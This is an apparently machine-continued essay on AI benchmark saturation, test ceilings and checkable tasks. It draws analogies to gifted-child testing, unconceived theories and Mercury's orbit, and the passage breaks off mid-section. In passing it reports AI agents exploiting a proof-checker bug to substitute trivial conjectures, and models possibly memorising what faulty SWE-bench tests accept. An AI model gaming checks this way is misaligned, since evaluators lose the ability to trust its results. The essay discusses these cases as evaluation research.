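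Wright's justification is that nobody would have given this person the test without thinking it relevant, so the person is probably only slightly beyond its range. That is sensible for a child whose teacher chose the test, but it is a poor assumption for an AI system that may be far ahead of everything its evaluators have tested before, because how far ahead it is is what they are trying to measure. Even for children, ACER's *Why was my student’s scale score higher than the most difficult item*, a help page from an Australian testing organization, warns teachers that an all-correct result contains very little evidence of what the student cannot do, so the estimate is less certain and may be too high.

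A perfect score is still evidence that the test-taker has at least a certain ability, but it puts no upper limit on that ability. Someone with an ability of 3.5 would get full marks on the 100-item test only about one time in twenty, so a perfect score is good evidence of an ability above 3.5.

*Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) applies the Rasch model to AI, treating language models as the test-takers and benchmark questions as the items. The Rasch model assumes a single ability, but language models also differ systematically in which questions they do well on, so the paper adds a term for this. Figures from a real benchmark would therefore be less clean than those in the table, but precision would still fall near the top.

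### Giving children a test for older students

Psychologists who study gifted children encountered this problem more than a century ago. In 1916 Leta Hollingworth gave the Stanford-Binet intelligence test to a boy known as Child E, aged eight years and four months. According to the Davidson Institute's *discovering highly gifted students*, he passed everything meant for twelve-year-olds and earned another 27 months of credit on the levels for fourteen-year-olds and adults. Hollingworth had shown that testers can learn more about a child who is too good for the usual test by using one made for older people, a method now called above-level testing. But Child E found even the adult items fairly easy, and she concluded that the test's ceiling was too low for him.

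Julian Stanley, a psychologist at Johns Hopkins University, turned the method into a large research programme. The programme began when a computer instructor introduced him to a boy named Joseph Bates. According to Nature (2016), Stanley gave Bates several tests, including the SAT, a university admissions exam that Americans normally take between the ages of 16 and 18. Bates scored well above the threshold for admission to Johns Hopkins and enrolled there at 13.

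The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which Stanley started in 1971, found most of its participants through standardized tests that schools already gave to children of about twelve (Lubinski, Webb and colleagues, 2001, *Top 1 in 10,000*). The researchers invited children who scored in the top few percent to take college entrance exams such as the SAT. These children were all near the top on the school tests, but their SAT scores spread out much as those of students finishing high school do. *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise* (Wai and Brown, 2021) describes the purpose of the harder exams as providing "measurement headroom".

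The new differences between very bright children would matter little if the children went on to do equally well. Many people believed that ability stops mattering above some threshold, so the researchers followed the children into adulthood to see whether this was true.

Lubinski and Benbow (2021), in *Intellectual Precocity*, report on more than 2,300 participants in the top 1% of ability. The researchers divided them into quarters by their SAT scores at age 13 and compared their achievements over 25 years later. The top quarter were more likely than the bottom quarter to have earned a doctorate, published research, obtained a patent or reached a high income, although the bottom quarter also did much better than the general population. Lubinski and Benbow say that over a third of the whole range of ability lies within the top 1%, which an ordinary school test would compress into a few marks.

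Better education could explain some of this, since high scorers tend to go to better universities for longer. *Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity* compared people with the same level of degree. Among its 1,586 participants, those with higher early SAT scores were more likely to have a patent or scientific publication at each level. But a high score at 13 may have brought a child encouragement and special classes, which could explain part of the result. Most of the evidence also comes from one group of researchers. Still, Wai and Brown's review of the wider literature found little consistent support for the idea that intelligence stops contributing to creativity above a threshold. Several of the studies supporting that idea had small samples.

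Lubinski and Benbow think that badly designed research, including tests with ceilings too low to separate the most able people, led people to believe that ability stops mattering above a threshold. If a test gives the same mark to people of different ability, their later achievements will still differ, and ability will seem to have stopped mattering. AI evaluators can make a similar mistake if they conclude that progress has stopped because several generations of models have nearly the same score.

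The measures of success also had to be hard enough to tell strong people apart. By the age of 23, 93% of the top-1-in-10,000 group that Lubinski and colleagues followed had a bachelor's degree, so a degree barely distinguished one member from another. The researchers had to look at rarer achievements such as patents. An evaluator checking whether a hard benchmark predicts anything useful has the same difficulty, because the practical tasks used for comparison may also be too easy.

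Making a test harder helps distinguish strong performers only in the abilities it covers. The SAT had mathematical and verbal sections but did not measure spatial reasoning, such as picturing how an object looks when it turns, and harder verbal questions would not have revealed differences in that ability. In the late 1970s, 563 participants took separate spatial tests, and 35 years later researchers examined whether they had published in the humanities, in medicine or in science, or had obtained patents. SAT scores alone accounted for 10.5% of the variation between these kinds of achievement, and adding the spatial scores raised this to 18%.

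### When there is nobody abler to borrow from

Above-level testing can use the SAT to measure a twelve-year-old because many seventeen-year-olds have already taken it, so its makers know how hard each question is. Testers estimate both a question's difficulty and a person's ability from the pattern of right and wrong answers. If nobody answers a question correctly, its difficulty has no finite estimate, for the same reason that a perfect score gives no finite estimate of ability. A test-maker can write a question that everyone gets wrong, but cannot tell from those wrong answers whether it is slightly too hard for them or far too hard.

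There are no harder tests for people at the top of the human range. Some of the children in the American studies reached the SAT's ceiling before they were 13. Lubinski and colleagues had to extrapolate to describe them. They assumed that a combined SAT score of 800 before the age of 13 marked the cutoff for the top 1% in general intelligence, which is 2.32 standard deviations above average. They then counted each further 141 points as one more standard deviation and converted the total to an IQ. A child with 1,200 points would get an IQ of about 182, and the average for their 320 participants was 186.

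If IQs followed a normal distribution that far out, only about one person in 26 million would reach 186. Yet to join the group, children needed only a mathematical or verbal score that about one child in 10,000 achieves. The estimates may still rank the children sensibly against each other, but they can't be read as ranks in the population, because no one has ever tested enough children to establish what score one in 26 million would reach.

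Some test-makers tried to measure this range directly. In 1985 the magazine *Omni* printed Ronald Hoeflin's Mega Test, a set of 48 untimed problems meant to identify people as rare as one in a million. Hoeflin had no group of known one-in-a-million people to try it on, so he relied on readers who chose to send in their answers and report their scores on ordinary tests, which had lower ceilings than his. Solving nearly all of the problems was presumably a sign of great ability, but the IQs assigned to the highest scores were extrapolated, with no data in that range to check them.

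AI evaluators have long used a form of above-level testing. When language models became too good for school exams, evaluators gave them questions written for graduate students and then for specialists. This stops working once a system is better than every specialist. Evaluators can still collect unsolved problems, but they won't learn how hard those problems are until a later system starts solving them. Even then, they will have only a small sample of systems. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that difficulties estimated from tens or hundreds of models can be much less precise than those from large samples of people, and only a few of those models are ever near the frontier. Evaluators can also put several tests on one scale by using systems that took more than one of them, but someone still has to supply the hard items.

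### How many AI benchmarks have saturated

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) sets out to measure how common saturated benchmarks are. It calls a benchmark saturated when the top systems' scores are statistically alike and approaching the benchmark's ceiling, so that it no longer reliably separates those systems. If the scores are alike but still have room to rise, the benchmark has only stagnated, and a new kind of system might separate from the rest and make it useful again. Akhtar and colleagues admit that it is often hard to tell saturation from stagnation, because good estimates of a benchmark's noise and real ceiling are rare.

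They measure saturation with an index based on the best score and the fifth-best. They chose the fifth because most benchmarks had results for only about five to seven recent, highly capable models. The calculation is

R = (best score − fifth-best score) ÷ standard error of the difference

index = exp(−R²)

The index is 1 if the top five are tied, and it falls towards 0 as the gap grows relative to the noise from the limited number of questions. For scores s₁ and s₅, written as fractions, the standard error is √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) ÷ n], where n is the effective number of questions. By default, Akhtar and colleagues set n to the square root of the actual number, because benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to hundreds of thousands and they did not want the biggest ones to look unsaturated just because of their size.

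That choice makes a great difference. Take a benchmark of 400 questions on which the best system scores 95% and the fifth-best 93%.

| Effective number of questions | Standard error of the difference | R | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (the default) | 7.5 points | 0.27 | 0.93 |
| 400 (all of them) | 1.7 points | 1.19 | 0.24 |

Akhtar and colleagues label an index of 0.9 or more "very high" saturation and anything from 0.01 up to 0.3 "low", so the same two scores can lead to opposite descriptions. Moreover, the "low" result does not mean that the benchmark reliably separates the two systems. By the usual 95% standard, the gap would have to be 1.96 standard errors, which corresponds to an index of about 0.02. (The formula also treats the two systems as if they had answered different questions. They answered the same ones, and a question-by-question comparison can often detect a smaller difference.)

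To test how much their settings mattered, the researchers used the full number of questions instead of its square root. The ranking of benchmarks by saturation stayed much the same, with a rank correlation of 0.92. Only 18% of the benchmarks kept the same label, though most moved only to a neighbouring one. The index is therefore better for comparing benchmarks than for counting how many have saturated.

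The sample was drawn mainly from the 190 benchmarks used in 61 reports that major AI developers released between January 2022 and November 2025. It included text-only benchmarks that appeared in at least five reports and had clear scoring and up-to-date results. Others were added from highly cited papers and to cover neglected types, bringing the total to 60. With the default settings, 29 of the 60 had an index of at least 0.7, which counts as high saturation, and 14 of those were at 0.9 or above.

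Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were already highly saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old. This trend was not statistically significant by itself, but age was one of the two most consistent predictors of saturation when the researchers analysed many properties together. They suspect that developers keep optimizing their systems for a fixed benchmark until the scores converge. A benchmark's popularity, measured by citations, had no significant association with saturation once they accounted for age.

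Test size was the other consistent predictor. Larger benchmarks were less saturated, so Akhtar and colleagues recommend larger tests. More questions reduce noise, but the finding follows partly from the formula for their index, which divides by a number that grows with the test. If the 400-question benchmark had 10,000 questions and the same scores, its index would fall from 0.93 to 0.70. Extra questions also help only if the systems sometimes get them wrong. As the Rasch example showed, a tester may need thousands of easy items to measure as precisely as with a hundred hard ones.

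Many evaluators keep their test questions secret so that developers cannot train on them. The study found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, but only four of the 60 were private, so it could easily have missed one. Secrecy probably has limited effect on saturation anyway, because it protects against memorized answers, and a system that can answer every question without having memorized the answers will reach the ceiling of a secret test too.

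Benchmarks compiled by experts resisted saturation better than others of comparable age. Akhtar and colleagues cite ARC-AGI, a collection of abstract visual puzzles, as one that remained unsaturated for a long time. They are cautious about the cause because the groups differed in age, with crowdsourced benchmarks tending to be older. The result fits the idea that a test is limited by what its contributors know. If that is the explanation, expert curation delays saturation only while the experts know more than the systems.

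The index measures how closely the top scores cluster, not how near they are to a ceiling. Akhtar and colleagues use the best score so far in place of the true ceiling, so the best system is always at it. On MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, the top five systems scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, which left the best almost no room to improve, and the index was 0.92. On LiveBench, whose makers regularly replace its questions, the index was even higher, at 0.99, although the top scores were only about 79%. By the study's own definition, LiveBench had probably stagnated, even though systems could still improve on it.

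Similar scores on one test also do not show that systems are equally capable. In *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, which uses data up to March 2026, Amin (2026) found that the five best systems on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, scored within 1.3 percentage points of one another. The same five were spread over 9.1 points on GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions.

### Three kinds of ceiling

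The most obvious limit on what a test can measure is its maximum score. The International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students, has six problems worth seven points each. AFP reported in *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* that two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, announced in July 2026 that their AI systems had earned full marks on that year's problems. NDTV reported in *AI Just Solved One Of World's Toughest School Math Test Perfectly* that seven of the 666 human contestants also had perfect scores. These scores can't be used to rank the two systems against each other or against those seven students.

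Full marks on the Olympiad's six problems give only a loose lower bound on a system's mathematical ability. A system that could solve 61% of such problems would still get all six right about one time in twenty, assuming they were equally hard for it. Full marks give no upper bound, and there is clearly a great deal of ability beyond them, since AI systems have proved conjectures that had defeated professional mathematicians. Evaluators can simply use harder problems, as long as ones with checkable answers are available.

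Faulty items create a ceiling below the maximum score, which is much harder to see than a ceiling at the maximum. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. To solve one, a system has to change the code so that it passes a set of automated tests. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value. Many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions, and models had seen some of the problems in training. Akhtar and colleagues cite this case as a plateau that reflects flaws in the evaluation rather than a limit of the systems.

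Suppose that 50 of the 500 problems have tests that a correct solution would pass only by luck. A perfect programmer would then score about 90%. If one system scores 89% and another 94%, the second is not necessarily better, since it may have memorized what the faulty tests accept. A score above the 90% ceiling can be a reason for suspicion. But evaluators do not know the ceiling in advance. To find it, they have to examine the problems that strong systems keep failing and decide whether each problem is hard or its test is wrong. As with the chess answer keys, this works only while someone can tell whether a system's answer is right.

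A benchmark can also have a ceiling because it scores systems only on whether they do as well as people. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do, and it counts how often the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Remote Labor Index*, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that by November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, while Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra were both at about 21%. The benchmark is far from saturated, and it clearly separates the best system from the next two.

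Akhtar and colleagues deliberately leave human performance out of their definition, because systems that have all passed the human level may still get different scores. If people average 700 on a 1,000-question test, for example, those systems could score anywhere from 701 to 1,000. The Remote Labor Index, however, counts a project as a success once the work matches the professional's, and gives no extra credit for better work. An agent that barely matched professionals on every project would score 100%, and so would one whose work clients would pay ten times as much for. To tell those two apart, graders would have to compare the agents' work directly.

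## Is benchmark saturation the same failure as not conceiving a theory?

Experts who thought they had prepared well enough can be surprised by both overlooked theories and saturated benchmarks. If these are the same kind of failure, every saturated benchmark is further evidence that people cannot test for abilities they haven't imagined.

| | Overlooking a theory | Saturating a benchmark |
|---|---|---|
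| Who fails | Everyone working on the problem | The people who wrote the test |
| What they lack | A rival explanation that fits the evidence | Items hard enough for later systems |
| How people find out | Someone proposes the missing theory, sometimes centuries later | The strongest systems' scores bunch near the top |
| What repairs it | The missing theory | Harder items, often of the same kind |

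Darwin could have studied his gemmules for another decade without noticing that his list of hypotheses was missing one. The makers of a benchmark, however, can see it saturating even if they don't know how the best systems work, and they can often fix it by writing harder questions. So the two failures look quite different at first. The argument that they are alike depends on treating a benchmark as a scientific instrument.

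### Instruments nobody has thought of

Rowbottom extends the argument about unconceived theories to experiments, methods and instruments. Scientists judge theories by the evidence they have, which depends on the experiments somebody has thought of. In 1798, about seventy years after Newton died, Henry Cavendish measured the average density of the Earth using a torsion balance, in which a wire twists under very small forces. Newton's theory of gravity made the measurement meaningful.

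Blind trials are a better example because they needed no new equipment. People could have run them for centuries, but the first on record was run in the late eighteenth century by commissioners whom Louis XVI of France appointed to investigate a supposed healing force called animal magnetism. Pfungst's test of Clever Hans, with a questioner who did not know the answer, was also a blind trial. The method was more than a hundred years old by 1904, when the official study declared the horse's abilities genuine. Even after someone has thought of a method, somebody still has to think of using it in the case at hand.

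Rowbottom also imagines archaeologists in 1850 who dig up an ancient civilization's murals and take them to show ducks. They have never heard of rabbits, which in this story died out long ago. When someone finds a preserved rabbit, a young archaeologist realizes that the murals may show rabbits instead. The same murals are now evidence for something else. An evaluator could similarly read an AI system's answers and not recognize signs of an unfamiliar ability in them.

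This comparison works well for deciding what to test and for interpreting the results, but poorly for saturation. A saturated benchmark is an existing test that has become too easy, whereas investigators had no blind trials at all before someone thought of them. The equivalent in AI is a benchmark that nobody has written, which cannot saturate because it produces no scores.

Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, that benchmarks also narrow what researchers go on to discover. They borrow the term exaptation from biology, where it describes a trait that evolved for one purpose and later became important for another. For example, bones that helped early mammals move their jaws became part of the middle ear. Ideas can also become useful for new purposes, but only if somebody keeps working on them in the meantime. Lotfi and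 colleagues think researchers will drop ideas that do not score well yet if their field rewards benchmark scores.

Lotfi and colleagues' main example is the neural network. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, a rival method called the support vector machine outperformed neural networks on benchmarks, and researchers turned their attention to it. Neural networks became the basis of modern AI once people had better training methods, more data and fast graphics chips. The mathematical core of backpropagation, the standard way of training them, first appeared in a 1970 Finnish-language master's thesis about rounding errors that did not mention neural networks. Lotfi and colleagues conclude that AI researchers could not have specified in advance what they needed, and so could not have built a benchmark for it.

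This is a reasonable worry about how people choose research projects, but it is a different problem from measuring a system wrongly. The benchmarks of 2000 were a fair measure of which method worked better at the time. Researchers had known about neural networks for decades, but they did not foresee how good the networks would become with faster chips and more data.

It is also hard to say how much benchmarks have harmed the field. Lotfi and colleagues concede that all the ideas they cite eventually succeeded, and that nobody can observe the ones that were abandoned. They compare this to conservation, where people protect many species because they don't know which will turn out to matter. That justifies funding a variety of research, but it does not show that benchmarks have caused any important idea to be abandoned.

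### Errors about speed

The makers of most saturated benchmarks could describe the tasks and knew the answers. This was true even of FrontierMath, a set of 300 questions meant to test the limits of AI's mathematical ability. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* reports that the questions range from upper-undergraduate level to ones that challenge Fields Medal-winning mathematicians. About forty exceptional students and subject specialists, in eight teams, attempted 23 of them with four and a half hours and internet access. OpenAI's o4-mini model beat the average team but solved fewer questions than all the teams combined. So the model was ahead of most of these people on a test whose answers other people knew.

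People misjudged how quickly the scores would rise. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts, including his own, with what happened. After joining a forecasting panel in August 2025, he estimated that AI would reach 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. He was more optimistic than most, but the best score was already 40% by the end of 2025, and it reached 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, he expected 23% by the end of 2026, but AI reached 53% a year earlier.

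The Rasch model gives a rough estimate of the error in Todd's forecast, if we pretend that all the FrontierMath questions are equally hard. Scores rose from 40% to 94% in about nine months, an improvement of about 3.2 units of ability. Todd had expected a rise from 32% to 97%, or about 4.2 units, to take three or four years. By this measure, AI improved three or four times as fast as he had forecast.

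Todd gives two main reasons for the mistake. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often picked a number halfway between the faster trend and the slower one. He also hadn't fully appreciated that, when progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is the same size as a rise from 10% to 20%. He had corrected both errors by the end of 2025, and his forecasts improved. He could do this because he was able to check his forecasts against new scores, whereas Darwin had no similar way to find out how many theories he was missing.

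Forecasters have not always underestimated AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports a survey whose median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%; the result was 40.7%. The survey's forecast for Cybench, a hacking benchmark, was 20 percentage points too low. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario of very rapid progress and found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as they predicted, an estimate they later revised to about 75%. We would expect people guessing at a rate of progress to err in both directions.

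One error seems deeper. In December 2024, more than a thousand published AI researchers estimated when AI would solve an unsolved mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem, and their median answer was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. He had put the chance of such a solution by December 2027 at 7%, partly because he thought there might be a large gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having new insights.

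He was therefore wrong about how two abilities are related and how fast they would improve. But he and the researchers had a clear idea of the achievement they were being asked about. They named it and predicted when it would happen, which nobody could have done for general relativity in 1785.

### An induction over benchmarks

Even so, experts have been surprised many times. The blog Planned Obsolescence found that the progress of language models surprised most of them in 2022 and 2023. Someone impressed by Stanford's New Induction might construct a similar argument about benchmarks:

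1. Tests that their makers expected to last have soon become saturated.
2. So the tests that people now expect to last will soon become saturated.
3. So people cannot build tests for abilities beyond what they can conceive.

People writing about saturation naturally pick benchmarks that saturated, just as Stanford's critics say he picked scientists whose theories were later replaced. The pattern is weaker in a broader sample. Akhtar and colleagues found high saturation in nearly half of the 60 benchmarks they studied.

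It is also unclear what should count as a case. If each set of questions is a separate case, AI evaluators have a long record of failure. If the case is the practice of collecting hard questions and replacing them once they become too easy, the same history shows one method working for many years. Whether chess evaluation failed also depends on which tests we include, because the Bratko-Kopec positions stopped being meaningful while ratings based on wins and losses did not.

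"Soon" is just as vague. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) contrasts the early image-recognition benchmarks MNIST and ImageNet, which were useful for years, with recent ones that last only months. Unless a test's makers wrote down how long they expected it to last, we can't tell whether they were wrong about that.

The most serious problem with the argument is that benchmark makers deliberately set their tests near the limit of what current systems can do. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* recommends that the best models should initially score between 0.1% and 10%, and considers a benchmark useless from the start if the top model already scores 80%. A test designed this way will saturate if systems keep improving, so its saturation doesn't show that its makers couldn't conceive of more capable systems.

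Ofir Press, who created the programming benchmark SWE-bench, suggests that benchmark makers choose questions so hard that models would still score zero if they became three times better. Such a benchmark would last longer, but it could not distinguish between models until some of them started to solve the questions. A maker who wants useful results this year therefore has good reason to choose questions that will be too easy in a few years.

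The first two steps are therefore a fair rule of thumb for fixed sets of questions while progress continues, but they give little support to the third. That would take cases where the makers tried to write harder items and could not think of any, or could not tell whether the answers were right. Such cases may be coming. Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time* discusses a successor to FrontierMath made up of unsolved research problems, so its makers no longer have a list of answers.

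### Mercury's orbit

If a future system has an ability nobody has conceived, a test might still detect it, because a test can detect an effect before anyone has thought of the idea that explains it. For example, astronomers measured an effect of general relativity 56 years before Einstein completed the theory.

Mercury's orbit is an ellipse that slowly turns, so the point closest to the sun, the perihelion, moves a little further round on each orbit. In the 1840s the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier was calculating tables of Mercury's motion. *A special centennial* (Sheehan and Misch, 2016) describes how he tested them on the transit of 1845, when Mercury passed across the face of the sun. Earlier tables had been wrong by a day for the transit of 1707 and by 53 minutes for the one in 1786. An observer in Cincinnati found Le Verrier's prediction was right to within 16 seconds and thought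 this miraculous, but Le Verrier was dissatisfied and stopped the printing of his tables.

He published his final results in 1859. According to the history-of-mathematics archive MacTutor, he had compared his theory with Paris observations from 1801 to 1842 and with all the recorded transits of Mercury. The pull of the other planets should have turned Mercury's perihelion by 527 arcseconds per century, but it was turning by 38 more. In 1882 the American astronomer Simon Newcomb added six later transits and revised the excess to 43. Over a century, that excess adds up to about one-fortieth of the width of the full moon.

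Smith, in *Closing the Loop*, gives Newcomb's figures from 1895:

| Motion of Mercury's perihelion | Arcseconds per century |
|---|---|
| As seen from the Earth | about 5,600 |
| After correcting for the wobble of the Earth's axis | 575.1 |
| Predicted from the pull of the other planets | 531.7 |
| Unexplained | 43.4 ± 2.1 |

Astronomers found the 43 arcseconds only by subtracting everything Newton's theory could explain from what they observed. The measurement therefore required a theory, but an incorrect one was enough.

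They also needed very precise observations. During a transit, the position of the Earth reduces the error in locating Mercury, and transit records went back to the seventeenth century. Mercury's unusually elongated orbit also helped. The unexplained turning of the orbit shifted the planet's position in transits by about 8.9 arcseconds per century. If Venus's nearly circular orbit had turned by the same amount, Venus's position would have shifted by less than 0.3 arcseconds, too little to measure well at the time.

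The most important difference is that a benchmark question usually needs a person who knows the correct answer, whereas astronomers could check their predictions of Mercury's position by observing it. They could learn that their theory was wrong without knowing the correct one.

The measurement did not show astronomers why they were wrong. John Couch Adams, who had helped predict the existence of Neptune, correctly wrote that the transits left "no doubt of the reality of the phenomenon", in a passage quoted in the *History of the Royal Astronomical Society*. He added that the only way to account for it seemed to be small planets or scattered matter inside Mercury's orbit, but that explanation was wrong.

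Astronomers also could not tell in advance that Mercury's anomaly was the important one. Smith quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg, who pointed out that the motions of the Moon and two comets were also anomalous, and that astronomers needed a theory to know which anomalies mattered. Newcomb had found another in the orbit of Venus, about three times as large as its probable error. The physicist Harold Jeffreys questioned general relativity in the 1910s because it could not explain the Venus anomaly. When an astronomer recalculated Venus's motion in the 1950s, the anomaly disappeared.

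The Moon still deviated from its predicted position by up to 15 arcseconds after astronomers had accounted for more than 1,400 separate effects of gravity. In 1939 Harold Spencer Jones showed that Mercury and the sun deviated in step with the Moon, each in proportion to its apparent speed. This meant that the Earth's rotation, which astronomers used as their clock, was slightly irregular. Evaluators can similarly reason that if many unrelated AI systems fail the same question, the fault may be in the question.

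Astronomers did not measure other effects of general relativity until the theory predicted them. The Lick Observatory in California built special cameras to search for the supposed planet Vulcan during eclipses. In 1908 the cameras recorded 300 stars near the sun. The search required only checking whether each dot was a known star, and all of them were. Einstein later predicted that the sun's gravity would bend starlight, so that stars near the sun would appear slightly out of place. The observatory looked for this with much the same equipment, after rearranging one of the Vulcan cameras. Clouds ruined its attempt in 1914, its results in 1918 were inconclusive, and British teams succeeded in 1919.

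Mercury's perihelion was different because astronomers were already tracking it. People could detect an ability that nobody has conceived in the same way if it changes something they already record, such as who wins a game. If it affects only things that nobody records, they may need to conceive of the ability before they can find it.

Evaluators of AI also lack anything as accurate as Newton's theory. Newcomb noticed an excess of 43 arcseconds because his other figures were accurate to within about two. Forecasts of benchmark scores are often wrong by 20 percentage points or more. If some of the surprising rise on FrontierMath had come from an entirely new way of doing mathematics, nobody could have told from the scores, because faster ordinary progress would have looked the same.

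### Which failures were failures of conception

Some of the best-known misjudgements in AI research were not failures to conceive of an idea. "Generative Adversarial Nets" (2014) introduced a method in which one network produces images and another tries to tell them from real ones. The paper did not claim that its images were better than those from existing methods, and one reviewer thought it might not be strong enough for the conference. Lotfi and colleagues note that the conference accepted it anyway and that it became one of the most cited papers in machine learning. The reviewer underestimated the idea but could conceive of it, having just read a description.

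Computer-vision benchmarks are a more plausible example of a failure of conception. Their makers defined tasks using fixed sets of labels, particular sensors and controlled conditions, and these assumptions later proved a poor fit for robots and for images unlike those in the tests. If it had not occurred to the makers that a system could do well on their pictures and badly on slightly different ones, they failed to conceive of the problem. But they may have known this and kept the tasks simple to make the benchmarks feasible to build. Lotfi and colleagues give no evidence that would settle which it was.

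Lotfi and colleagues also suggest that tests of AI safety may be failing in this way now. Whether a photograph shows a bird is a matter of fact, but they argue that people have to decide together what counts as safe or aligned with human values. Evaluators already measure things like how often a model refuses harmful requests, but Lotfi and colleagues think the concepts needed to measure safety properly may not exist yet. They may be right, but their evidence is mostly that experts disagree about definitions, for instance because several reasonable standards of fairness cannot all be met at once. That shows that existing concepts conflict, which can happen even when none are missing. As with theories, the only way to prove conclusively that a concept is missing is to come up with it.

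There are clearer cases in grading. In the experiment described by Genewein and colleagues, for example, a bug let AI agents replace hard conjectures with trivial ones. The proof checker's builders presumably knew that software has bugs and that AI systems exploit them, but they had not thought of this particular trick and would have fixed the bug if they had.

The best candidate is SWE-bench Verified, the programming benchmark whose automated tests rejected many correct solutions. A programmer who writes such a test has to anticipate the different ways someone might fix the problem. When a test rejected a valid fix, its writer had probably thought of one kind of solution and not the others. These were unconceived alternatives in almost exactly Stanford's sense, though on a much smaller scale, and other programmers could recognize them as correct once they saw them. Rejecting them helped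 keep the maximum score below 100%, so in this case a failure of conception contributed to saturation.

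## Setting tasks that people can check but not solve

Unlike the programmers who wrote SWE-bench Verified's tests, someone who sets a sudoku does not have to anticipate how people will solve it. Anybody can check a finished grid against the rules, however the solver arrived at it. A task is checkable if people can verify a solution they could not have produced. With enough checkable tasks of the right difficulty, evaluators could test a system without imagining how it works.

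Factoring is the standard example. To factor a number is to find smaller whole numbers that multiply to give it. Someone who knows no faster method can factor 8,051 by dividing it by each prime in turn, starting with 2, 3 and 5, and will succeed on the 23rd attempt, with 83. Checking the answer takes one multiplication, 83 × 97.

Longer primes widen the gap greatly. Multiplying two d-digit numbers by the school method takes about d × d small multiplications, while factoring the product by trying every possible divisor can take nearly 10ᵈ divisions.

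| Digits in each prime | Small multiplications to check the answer | Divisions to find it by trial |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | up to 100 |
| 10 | 100 | up to 10 billion |
| 300 | 90,000 | up to 1 followed by 300 zeros |

Mathematicians know much faster methods than trial division, but even with the best known methods for ordinary computers, the work of factoring grows far faster than the work of checking as the numbers get larger. An evaluator can create factoring problems without being able to solve them, by choosing two large primes and publishing only their product.

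Multiplying the factors gives the same result however the system found them. The system might have used a textbook method, used one that no human has thought of, or stolen the primes from the evaluator's computer. The check shows only that the answer is right, so the evaluator has to rule out theft separately.

### What a proof checker checks

Until recently, only people who could follow a mathematical proof could check it. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* explains that a formal proof breaks the argument into steps so basic that a computer can verify each one. Most of the recent AI proofs use the programming language Lean for this.

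To prove in Lean that the sum of two even numbers is even, someone first writes the claim, using a definition of "even" as "twice some whole number". Then they supply the argument that one number is 2m and the other is 2n, so their sum is 2m + 2n, which equals 2(m + n). A small program called the kernel checks that each line follows from earlier ones by a permitted rule, such as the rule for taking out a common factor, and rejects the proof if any line does not. The kernel applies the same rules to a proof of four lines and to one of several million, and nobody has to know why the author chose those steps.

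Some of these proofs are now too long for anyone to read. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how the prime numbers are spread out. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Scott Aaronson, 2026) reports that the proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean. Reading one line per second, day and night, would take about 200 days.

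Lean can also check human work that no one person has mastered. The classification of finite simple groups catalogues the basic building blocks of symmetry. Its proof runs to tens of thousands of pages, and according to Quanta Magazine, nobody had fully understood it. The startup Axiom Math formalized the proof in late 2026 and reported 96 errors in 47 published papers, all minor and correctable.

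Anyone who accepts such a proof is still trusting the kernel. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a guide to interpreting these results, notes that Lean has had a soundness bug, the kind that can let a false proof through. The agents described earlier that swapped hard conjectures for trivial ones also exploited a bug in a checker. Checking the proof with a second, independent kernel makes such a bug less likely to go unnoticed.

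They also trust that the formal statement means what people think it means, and no kernel can check that. Bailey (2022) pointed out in a Lean forum thread, *Solving (Some) Formal Olympiad Problems*, that one of OpenAI's formal problems described the function f where it should have described g. An OpenAI researcher confirmed the mistake. A system could have proved the misstated version without solving the intended problem.

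Comparing a formal statement with its intended meaning takes much less work than reading the proof. OpenAI released solutions to ten open problems in August 2026, and according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a reader has twelve formal statements to check instead of 249 pages of mathematics. The work also depends on how many new definitions a statement needs, since each one is another place for a mistake. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes a result about the Riemann zeta function whose statement is nine lines long and uses a definition from Lean's shared mathematical library, which leaves little room for tricks.

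People are also trying to make the comparison more systematic. HumanLean flags mismatches in AI proofs, and *Millennium Prize Problems Status Update* (Cole, 2026) reports that a test on nine papers found no errors. That is encouraging, but nine papers are a tiny fraction of what AI systems produced that autumn.

### Making a task bigger

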